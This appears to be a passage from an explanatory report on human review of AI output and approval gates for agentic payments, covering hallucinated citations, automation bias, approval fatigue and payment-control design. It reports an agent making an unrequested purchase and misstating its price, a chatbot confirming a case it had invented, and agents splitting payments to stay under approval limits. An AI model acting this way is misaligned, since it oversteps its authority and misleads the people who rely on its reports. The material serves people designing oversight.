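By the time of the apology, Deloitte had completed an independent review of the whole report under its chief risk officer, corrected the citations and the court summary, and said that the report's findings and recommendations still stood. That may be so, but readers use references to decide whether to believe findings, and the department had paid for independent assurance. At the department's request, Deloitte refunded the final instalment of A$97,587.

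Fortune (2025) described another such Deloitte report from the same year, a 526-page study for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. It cited made-up papers, some attributed to people who said they had never worked together.

### EY's report on loyalty programs

In May 2026, EY Canada withdrew a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty programs, just after GPTZero published an analysis of it. GPTZero classed 16 of the report's 27 references as hallucinated, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*, the firm confirmed the withdrawal and said the report was not connected to any client work.

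EY had credited the report to two partners and a senior manager. The firm said it was reviewing how the report came to be released, but did not say what anyone had checked before publication.

The text contains a contradiction that a careful reader could have found without checking any sources, which suggests that nobody read it closely. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* points out that the executive summary values all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and says that 30–50% of them go unused. Page 10 values the unused points alone at $200 billion, which would make the total at least $400 billion.

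One of the references was a McKinsey report that does not exist. GPTZero traced it to a blog post from six months earlier that listed the same report. A reviewer who searched for the title could have found it cited elsewhere and taken that as confirmation, so reviewers need to find the work itself.

KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents a month after EY withdrew one of its own reports. GPTZero found that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations pointed correctly to their sources, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. UBS, Transport for London and others said the report's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading. KPMG replied that it expects its staff to follow guidelines that include human oversight and checking sources. The report is separate from KPMG's quarterly surveys, but it is a reason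 to read the firm's other AI publications with care. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described similar problems in several PwC reports, so all of the Big Four accounting firms have now faced such findings.

### Court filings with invented cases

A lawyer who signs a US federal court filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. This is a clear example of a person taking responsibility for a text by releasing it.

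The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Steven Schwartz researched a brief with ChatGPT, which supplied court decisions that did not exist. He was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca checked it for style and obvious mistakes but did not read any of the cases. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

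The firm had a maker and a checker, but the checker read the brief without verifying it. Schwartz tried to verify one case by asking the AI system that had invented it.

The problem also occurs at firms with far greater resources. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prominent US law firms, apologized to a New York court for a filing that repeatedly misquoted the bankruptcy code and miscited cases.

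In many of these cases, the quickest check would have revealed a problem. Looking up all 27 of EY's references at a minute each takes less than half an hour. But public failures are a biased sample. Outsiders can quickly prove that a source does not exist, and GPTZero has automated the search, so invented sources are the errors most likely to make the news. If a consultant takes a plausible figure from the wrong table and puts it in a confidential report, the client may never find out.

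### Whether a person and a model together beat either alone

Many firms expect a person and a model together to do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

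Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, a medium to large effect (Hedges' g of 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, a small effect (g of −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

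One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. The AI alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. Giving people the final say therefore raised errors from 27 to 31 per hundred. In classifying images of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

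Simple arithmetic shows how a diligent reviewer can make results worse. The formula for wrong payments counts only the errors she stops, but a reviewer who edits output can also spoil correct items. Let f be the share of correct items that she wrongly changes. If she reviews everything, and d now stands for the share of wrong items that she puts right, then:

**errors after review = N × [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f]**

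Suppose the agent assigns 10,000 invoices to accounts and gets 100 wrong. The controller corrects 80 of them but also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 correct ones, which adds 99 new errors. The firm ends up with 119 errors instead of 100. Her review reduces the number of errors only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 0.8% of the correct entries.

If a weaker agent gets 1,000 entries wrong, the same controller corrects 800 of them but makes 90 correct entries wrong, which leaves 290 errors. Her review is very valuable while the agent is poor, but it can become harmful as the agent improves, even if she works as well as before.

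Human mistakes of this kind are common enough to matter. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which generative AI and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the cases where they disagreed, the AI was right and the person had made an error.

The meta-analysis is a limited guide to current practice because its experiments predate most business use of language models and about 85% of its results concern choices from a fixed set of options. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination of human and AI scored 0.19 above the better of the two alone, but this rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. A firm has better grounds to expect a joint gain from drafting reports, which is closer to the creation tasks, than from approving payments, which is closer to choosing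 from fixed options.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, which may be the more promising arrangement. At the invoice firm, the agent could compare amounts with purchase orders, and the controller could phone suppliers whose bank details have changed. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, though software vendors often present these as aids to oversight.

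A firm can test whether human review improves accuracy by comparing the model alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on a few hundred items with known answers. If the model alone does best, the firm may still want a reviewer, because it needs someone accountable or because the test included none of the rare errors that would do the most harm. But it should not count on the reviewer to make routine work more accurate.

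### Where review improved the work

Some of the best evidence for output review comes from clinical documentation. *For the record* summarizes research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figure may not apply fully to newer tools, because speech recognition transcribes what someone said, while a language model also determines what to include and how to phrase it.

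*Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students* reports a randomized trial in which AI drafted feedback and instructors edited it. The instructors corrected most of the errors and shortened the drafts, and the feedback kept its higher quality scores. But the drafts contained few errors, and the researchers examined only a small sample. The instructors also found editing as demanding as writing the feedback by hand.

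Clinicians who edit notes of their own consultations can compare the draft with what they remember, but many business reviewers can't. LoDuca couldn't check the cases in his brief against memory, nor can the invoice firm's controller check 10,000 deliveries that way. A firm can get closer to the clinical setting by giving each document to someone who knows its subject first-hand, such as the warehouse manager who received the goods.

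Even in medicine, people edit AI drafts far less than these results might suggest. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* includes editing data for 960 AI-drafted notes. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes untouched. They changed a median of 9% of the words, though averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

A low edit count may mean that the draft was good or that nobody looked at it closely. To find out what share of errors reviewers catch, a manager has to compare a sample of the finished documents with their sources.

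Review also takes time that the AI was meant to save. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 messages between patients and their doctors found that AI-drafted replies often create more editing work than they save. Many drafts were too long, failed to ask follow-up questions or included inaccurate medical details. Doctors may be able to answer short messages like these faster by writing the replies themselves than by checking drafts.

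### How teams that run agents check their output

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports how people who build agents evaluate them, based on a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use, and in-depth interviews with 20 teams. Of those with deployed systems, 74% rely on people to check whether outputs are correct, 52% use a language model as a judge, and 42% use fixed rules.

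The widely quoted 74% is the share of respondents who reported using human evaluation, and only 31 people answered the question. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere between about 57% and 86%. Pan and colleagues write that the teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the percentage doesn't show which one they relied on most. Human evaluation here also includes experts testing an agent during development, so the figure does not mean that people check 74% of outputs, or that 74% of teams check every output before use.

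The interviews indicate that people remain so important because most agents, other than those that write code, produce work that can't be tested quickly. Programmers can run an agent's code against a set of tests and learn within minutes whether it works, but a team whose agents handle insurance approvals learns about mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, and some of those that wanted one spent months collecting and labeling the data.

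Teams that used a language model as a judge always combined it with human review. Pan and colleagues describe a setup in which the judge scores its confidence in each response, experts receive the low-confidence ones, and people also check a random sample of the rest. As with any confidence threshold, wrong answers that score high never reach the experts.

The random sample is meant to reveal such errors, but it stops very few of them. Suppose the judge at the invoice firm marks 9,000 invoices as safe in a month and 40 of them are wrong. If the controller checks a random 5%, she reviews 450 invoices and can expect to find two of the 40. She could easily find none or four in any one month, so she needs several months of samples to tell whether the judge is getting worse.

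## Signing off an agent's payments, purchases and contracts

The controller at the invoice firm can use sampling to learn how often the agent is wrong. To stop a wrong payment, she needs an approval gate, which is software that holds the payment until she decides.

### One payment through an approval gate

Suppose the agent proposes to pay a packaging supplier's invoice for $4,200. In a well-designed system, this proposal is only a record of the payee, bank account, amount and invoice number, and the agent cannot send the money itself.

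Next, software checks the proposal against the firm's rules to see whether a person has to approve it. An interview with a maker of invoice software on the payments news site PYMNTS lists unusual locations, large amounts and other exceptions as reasons to involve someone. A change of bank details belongs on that list too, whatever the amount. The threshold for a large amount depends on how many payments the firm's reviewers can handle.

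The approval gate holds any payment that a rule selects. On Cloudflare's platform, a held task can wait for months without keeping the agent running. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and a message to a manager after 24 hours.

The controller then receives the request. Gleb Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, recommends that the screen show the recipient, the exact change, the records it affects, the money at stake and the consequences of going ahead. He also recommends giving the approver a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. If the screen has only "approve" and "reject" buttons, a controller who wonders why the bank account is new must either block a payment that is probably fine or approve it without an answer.

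The approval step also has to verify who is approving. Cloudflare's sample records whatever approver name the calling program supplies. A real firm would take the name from a secure login, because otherwise the log would not prove that the named person made the decision.

IBM has built a stricter version with Auth0, a login-software company, and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys. IBM's software checks each action an agent proposes against a policy and lets routine ones proceed. For a high-risk action, Auth0's software contacts the approver "out of band", through a separate channel from the one the agent is using. IBM's example of such a request is "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, the approver must also tap a security key, which creates a cryptographic record that the approver was present.

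This makes it much harder for an intruder, or the agent, to approve a payment in her name. But the tap can't show whether she opened the invoice. The example request also leaves out the bank account, so it would look the same if a fraudster had replaced Vendor X's account number in the supplier records. All three companies sell parts of this system, and IBM gives no figures on how many wrong payments the system stops.

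Once the controller approves, separate software sends the payment and logs what happened. Tsipursky recommends that the log identify the agent, what the firm allowed it to do, the person who decided, the version of the transaction on her screen and the result. Without that version, nobody investigating a mistake can tell whether she overlooked a wrong account number or was never shown it.

Commercial products already split preparation from release in this way. In August 2026, Coupa (2026), which sells purchasing and payment software, announced that one of its agents had "autonomously" run 14 payment batches in five weeks, with 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. Coupa's announcement doesn't mention a release step, but according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a person or a separate system has to approve the release before any money moves.

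A "separate system" can approve the release of a payment, so the payment could go out without any human decision. If a person approves it, she may be approving a whole batch at once. Coupa's batches averaged 171 payments and $1.4 million, and she could not judge that many payments from a total. She would need a list of the unusual ones, and would then depend on the software that chose them.

### An instruction to ask first

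A developer can also instruct or train the model to ask for approval before it buys anything, instead of building a gate. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) shows how this can fail. The columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had not asked it to buy them. While he was away from his computer, Operator ordered a dozen on the grocery site Instacart for $31.43, and he found out from an alert on his credit card app.

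OpenAI had said Operator would prompt users to confirm any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. After Fowler reported the incident, the company said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations "where the model should default to asking for user input". This suggests that the confirmation prompt depended at least partly on the model detecting that one was needed.

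Fowler had logged Operator in to grocery services that already stored his credit cards, so it could complete an order. An instruction to ask first makes an unapproved purchase less likely, but the model can still make one. With an external gate, the agent can request a purchase but can't pay for it. A separate program holds the card and password and uses them only when it finds a recorded approval. If the agent doesn't ask for approval, the eggs aren't ordered, which does much less harm than an unwanted order.

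Operator also misreported the price as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees. Fowler got the correct amount from his card company, whose software didn't depend on the agent. An approval screen should likewise take its figures from the order or invoice where possible, rather than from the agent's description.

Cloudflare lets developers require approval for individual tools. When model-written code tries to use one of these tools, the platform holds the request until someone approves or rejects it. The developer can test this by having the agent attempt a payment and checking that it doesn't go through before someone approves it.

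OpenAI has kept the ask-first rule in its later products. According to AARP, ChatGPT's agent mode asks permission before actions such as making a purchase, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. This training probably prevents many mistakes, and it is the main protection for people using agents on ordinary websites. But a firm's accountants can't inspect trained behavior the way they can inspect a rule in the payment system.

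An external gate controls only the transactions that pass through it. If the invoice firm's agent also has access to a web shop with a saved company card, it can order there without anyone's approval. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts "least privilege", giving an agent only the access its task requires, first among ten principles for managing agents. For payments, this means finding every card, password and account through which the agent could spend money and removing its access to those it doesn't need. This is worth doing even if nobody suspects the model of trying to bypass the gate.

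### Approving a basket or giving authority in advance

When an agent buys from another company, the seller also needs to know whether a person authorized the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a common method for proving this. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

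The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a buyer has authorized. Suppose the invoice firm's agent has prepared an order for 20 office chairs. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the merchant first sends a signed description of the order, with its items and price. An employee sees this order on a screen that no language model may control, and signs two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the chairs, and the payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that it may pay for them.

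Both mandates contain a hash of the order, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters the text. If the agent submits an order for 200 chairs with the employee's approval for 20, the two codes differ and the merchant must refuse the order. Ordinary software with fixed rules must do this check, because AP2 treats any agent in the process as a potential attacker.

The employee can also authorize a purchase before the agent has found anything to buy. She signs "open" mandates that set limits, such as up to 20 chairs at no more than $150 each. The agent later puts together an order and signs it with its own digital key, which the open mandates identify. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the order falls within the limits. Earlier descriptions of the protocol, such as PayPal's, call approval of a specific basket a "cart mandate" and advance authority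 an "intent mandate".

| | Approving a specific basket | Giving advance authority |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The final order and its price | The limits on what the agent may buy |
| Who signs the final order | The person | The agent, under limits that the person signed |
| What the software checks | The order is the one she signed | The order falls within her limits |
| What can still go wrong | She signs without reading | The order meets her limits but isn't what she wanted |

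The employee is in the loop under Baum and Laux's test when she approves the basket, but only on the loop for the purchase when she sets limits in advance. A vendor could truthfully call both "human-authorized", because her signature is on file in either case.

Fowler's egg order shows how far advance authority can protect a buyer. He had asked only for a search, so under AP2 there would have been no mandate, and a merchant that required one would have refused the order. The $31.43 order would also have failed if he had authorized a dozen eggs for up to $15 including delivery, but it would have passed if he had authorized "a dozen eggs" with no price limit. A merchant can't easily verify that an order meets his actual wish, the cheapest eggs available, because it knows only its own prices.

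### Changed orders and approvals that last too long

Even when the right person reviews a payment, the wrong payment can go through if the order changes after she approves it. In a hypothetical example from Tsipursky, an employee approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. If the system has recorded only that she approved "the machinery purchase", the larger order goes out under her name.

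The remedy is to tie the controller's approval to the exact transaction, as AP2 does with its hash. When she approves a payment, the invoice firm could store a hash of the payee, bank account, amount and invoice number. The payment software would recalculate the hash just before sending the money and return the payment to her if the two didn't match.

Requiring an exact match creates extra work, because even a $6 change in freight would cancel the approval and create another request. Tsipursky would require a new decision only for material changes, such as a different supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions. That is reasonable as long as the firm defines "material" in advance, without input from the agent. A small change in freight does little harm, but any change to a bank account number should require a new approval.

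An approval can also last longer than the approver intended. For example, a controller may log in to approve one payment, and the system then accepts further payments in her name until she logs out. Tsipursky suggests limiting each permission to one narrowly defined action and a short period, such as five minutes. AP2 similarly recommends that authority granted in advance expire as soon as the agent has had enough time to complete its task.

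An agent can still use the same approval twice within the five-minute limit. This can happen by accident, for instance if the connection fails after the bank has accepted a payment and the agent tries again. The payment software should therefore mark the approval as used before it sends any money. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to present its open mandates again unless the merchant or payment company has rejected the previous attempt. But this rule relies on the agent, the least trusted participant in AP2, so a cautious payment company would keep its own list of used mandates.

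A request can also go out of date before anyone approves it. If a payment waits three weeks for the controller's approval, a colleague may have already paid the supplier by hand, or the supplier may have closed the account. A gate that can hold a request for months should repeat its checks after the approval, immediately before the money leaves.

### Split payments and chains of authorized steps

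Limits on single actions are easy to get around if nothing limits the total. Suppose a company lets its customer service agent issue refunds of up to $500 without approval. The agent could issue $4,500 in ten refunds of $450 without a person reviewing any of them, although a single refund of $4,500 would need approval.

The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act* describes a similar hypothetical from Madhuri Chandoor, founder of the AI security company PromptHalo. A user who knows that refunds up to $50 need no review asks for ten $50 refunds instead of one $500 refund. Employees have long split purchases this way to stay below their approval limits. An agent might also do it without intending to deceive, because the system rejects the large amount and accepts the smaller ones.

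Chandoor would monitor the whole session and the agent's behavior over time, much as banks look for fraud across transactions. That may catch patterns nobody anticipated, but a cap on total spending is simpler and easier to test. At the invoice firm, a $5,000 limit per invoice alone would in theory let the agent spend up to $50 million a month without review, across 10,000 invoices. If the firm adds a monthly cap of $15,000 per supplier, a fourth payment of $4,900 to the same supplier in a month goes to the controller.

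The firm should also add up payments by bank account, because a fraudster can bill under several supplier names. If several agents work at once, the software has to reserve each amount against the cap before releasing the payment, or two agents could both spend the last $5,000. A uniform cap would send the controller many legitimate invoices from suppliers who deliver every week, so it makes sense to base each supplier's cap on its usual monthly total.

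Individually authorized steps can also add up to a result nobody would have approved. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, describe a technology company where agents in four business systems handled each sale. One agent prepared the quote. After the deal closed, others recorded the revenue, bought outside services needed to fulfil the contract and updated the salesperson's commission. Every agent had permission for its own step. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the company's margin on the deal after the cost of outside services.

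In a hypothetical example, a company makes a $100,000 sale that requires $85,000 of outside services, which leaves it $15,000. If the agent calculating commission has only the $100,000 figure and pays 20%, the commission is $20,000 and the company loses $5,000. An approver in any one of the four systems could check her part carefully and still miss the loss.

Acciarri and Sullivan recommend giving each transaction an identifier that all the systems share, so that someone can trace it from start to finish. They also recommend checking for conflicts between the agents' combined permissions, monitoring transactions continuously, and controlling changes to the software that passes work between agents. These measures are sensible, but the company could have prevented this loss with a single rule that held each commission until the cost of the services was known and sent any commission that exceeded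 the margin to a person.

Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which advises companies on such controls. They don't name the company, so the case may be a composite. They argue that its existing controls "weren't built for this", but a company that pays commission without deducting costs could lose money with human clerks too. Agents probably make the loss last longer, because no clerk handles the whole file and questions the odd numbers.

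### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

A payment that Citibank made in 2020, without any AI, is a good reason for a firm that discovers such a gap to look at the design before adding another approver.

Citibank was handling a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020, it meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent them about $894 million of its own money, according to the case summary in Midpage's *In re Citibank* (2022).

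One person entered the payment, another checked it and a more senior manager gave the final approval. Citibank's software required them to process the interest payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and to direct the principal to an account inside the bank. They had to enter that account in three fields but entered it in only one, which all three believed was enough. The software warned them that money would leave the bank but didn't show how much. Since they expected to send out the interest, the warning looked normal.

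A second approver is more useful if she makes different mistakes from the first. If two approvers each catch 80% of errors independently, only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they share a false belief about how the software works, both will miss every error that follows from it. A firm would therefore gain more from giving its second approver different information, such as the expected total from the loan agreement, than from showing both approvers the same screen.

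In this case a better screen would probably have been enough. The payment was more than a hundred times too large, and anyone who saw "$894 million will leave the bank" next to "expected: $7.8 million" would have stopped. A simple rule comparing the two amounts could have held the payment even if no one noticed the error.

Citibank noticed the error the next day and recovered about $385 million, but ten loan managers refused to return roughly $500 million. In February 2021, a federal court in New York ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned the ruling on 8 September 2022, as Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022) reports. It held that several warning signs should have led the recipients to call Citibank, and that the loan wasn't due for another three years. Under the New York rule that the loan managers relied on, a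 recipient can have a defense if the debt was already due and nothing suggested a mistake. A firm that pays by mistake may therefore have a weak claim to the money, so it is more important to catch the error before paying.

### Who is bound when an agent makes a contract

An agent can also commit a firm to pay later, by placing an order or accepting a supplier's terms. Under US law, such an order can generally bind the firm before anyone approves it, though managers may assume otherwise.

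Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under *Section 14* of the version enacted by the Massachusetts General Court, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The model law's drafters explained that the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. If a company sets up a computer to order goods when stock runs low, the orders it places belong to the company.

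If the invoice firm's purchasing agent orders 1,000 boxes instead of 100, the firm therefore can't cancel just because nobody approved the order. It may have a case under the general law of mistake, particularly if the seller had reason to notice the error. The model law is more generous to people who make a mistake while dealing with another party's machine. They can withdraw if the machine gave them no chance to correct the error, provided they report it promptly, return what they received and haven't benefited from it. This rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, but it gives a company whose agent sells to the public a reason to show customers a confirmation screen.

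The drafters had simple programs in mind, such as one that reorders stock at a fixed level. A language model can negotiate, and might accept a two-year minimum purchase that nobody at the firm had considered. A firm that let its agent negotiate would probably struggle to argue that the resulting deal isn't its own, but there is still little case law on the question.

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada. A man booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare afterward, but its employees later told him he couldn't.

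He claimed $880, the difference between the two fares. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability* reports that the tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this argument. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded the passenger $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

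*Moffatt* concerned wrong information from an airline's chatbot, which had not signed a contract on the airline's behalf. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a company must honor whatever its AI agrees to, although people often cite it as proof of this. Business Law Today also points out that the tribunal is not a court. Still, the tribunal's reasoning gives little support to a firm that wants to blame its software, and it is consistent with the US rule that an agent's acts are attributed to whoever uses it.

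A recorded approval therefore seldom determines whether the firm is bound, and is mainly useful as evidence. If a supplier claims that the firm ordered 1,000 boxes, a signed record of an order for 100 helps settle the dispute. AP2 keeps mandates and receipts partly for this purpose. The firm can also use the record to tell an approver's mistake from a system fault, because it shows which version she approved.

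The same record can also hurt the firm. If the controller approved an order for 1,000 boxes on a screen that clearly showed that quantity, the firm will find it harder to call the order a mistake, because a person with authority saw the terms and accepted them. IBM advertises its hardware key as providing "non-repudiation", meaning proof that a specific person authorized an action. A supplier could use that proof against the firm.

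A firm that wants its agent's orders to depend on human approval should tell its suppliers before the agent starts buying. Its supply contracts could make any order above $10,000 valid only with a purchase order signed by a named employee. A supplier that shipped without one would then have a much weaker claim to payment.

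## What repeated approval does to the reviewer

A named employee's signature on a purchase order protects the firm only if she still checks the order when it is her four-hundredth that week. Her catch rate, d, can fall over a day or over several years.

Research on pilots, radar operators and doctors points to four effects that make reviewers less likely to catch errors. Automation bias leads reviewers to accept a suggestion because a machine made it. Loss of vigilance makes them miss errors because errors are rare. Approval fatigue stops them from reading requests closely because they have answered so many. And if they no longer do the underlying work, they may lose the skill and awareness they need to recognize a mistake. These effects often occur together but develop at different speeds. Automation bias can affect the first invoice of the morning, while skills take months or years to fade.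 A break therefore helps a tired reviewer but doesn't restore lost skills.

### Automation bias

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a classic experiment in which students watched a set of gauges while doing other things during a simulated flight task. Half of them had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. These students knew the computer could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

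When the computer failed to report a problem that the gauges showed, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When the computer recommended something the gauges contradicted, the students using it followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

Both errors can happen at the hypothetical invoice firm. The agent may fail to flag a supplier's new bank account, so the controller never looks at it. Or the agent may label a duplicate invoice "matched, ready to pay", and she releases it even though the earlier payment is in the ledger. A second approver may not help much. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

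Expertise gives some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

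People agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own, according to research on anchoring cited by Mitchell and colleagues. An approval gate normally puts reviewers in this position, because the request reaches them as a finished proposal.

Relying on an accurate AI agent is usually sensible. If the agent is right 99% of the time, a controller who approves all its proposals will also be right 99% of the time. But she will approve every incorrect invoice, and the firm pays her to catch those.

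### Rare errors

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long a radar operator could usefully watch for submarines. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes his test, in which people watched a pointer tick around a blank clock face for two hours. Twelve times every half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that. The task took almost no skill, so they probably missed the jumps because their attention failed.

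People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

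The invoice firm's agent gets one invoice in a hundred wrong, or 100 out of 10,000. If the same miss rates applied there, a reviewer would miss 30 of those errors, compared with 160 if the agent got 1,000 invoices wrong. A tenfold improvement in the agent would therefore reduce wrong payments only about fivefold.

Comparing two account numbers side by side is easier than searching a cluttered picture, so reviewers' loss of accuracy could be smaller in practice than in these experiments. Some of the misses in the experiments are also just hasty keystrokes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the extra misses largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, although later experiments with harder images still found many.

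Other duties make the problem worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low reliability. When watching the system was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. A controller who approves payments between meetings and the month-end accounts is closer to the group that caught a third, especially if her agent has worked steadily for months.

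### Approval fatigue

Hospital staff knew about this kind of fatigue long before AI agents. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about tests and treatments. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional one per patient visit.

Tired approvers tend to say yes, unlike tired clinicians, who tend to dismiss reminders. Refusing holds up the work and may require an explanation, so fatigue mostly leads approvers to let errors through.

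The largest data set on AI agents comes from Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and describes approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". The company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97%. Neither post explains how Anthropic measured the share, so the difference is weak evidence that users became less careful.

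Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests many users are approving requests by reflex. They may be, but the rate alone can't prove it, because most of the requests may have been sound.

### What an approval rate can and cannot reveal

A perfect reviewer at the invoice firm would approve 99% of invoices, because 99% are correct. If f is the share of correct invoices that a reviewer wrongly rejects, and she sees all of them, then:

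**approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f**

If 1% of invoices are wrong, the catch rate can change the approval rate by at most one percentage point. Suppose 100 of 10,000 invoices are wrong. A controller who stops 80 of them and rejects 198 correct ones approves 97.2% of all invoices, almost the same rate as Claude Code's users, and lets 20 wrong payments through. A colleague who rejected 3% of invoices at random, without opening any, would approve 97% and let about 97 wrong payments through.

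Suppose fatigue lowers the controller's catch rate from 0.8 to 0.5. The firm then makes 10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 1 × 0.5) = 50 wrong payments a month instead of 20. She still reviews every invoice, and the log still holds 10,000 decisions under her name. If she rejects as many correct invoices as before, her approval rate rises from 97.2% to 97.5%, a change managers are unlikely to notice.

By comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do disagree with the same product when they review plans instead of commands. But a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design, and a routine command gives her less to disagree with. The difference between the two rejection rates therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users miss.

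Measuring that requires planting errors, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The drop fits approval fatigue, but testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it varied the timing at random. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, since the testers missed about 83% of the early commands too. Some may have trusted the agent too much, failed to understand the command,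 or not cared what happened in a test environment.

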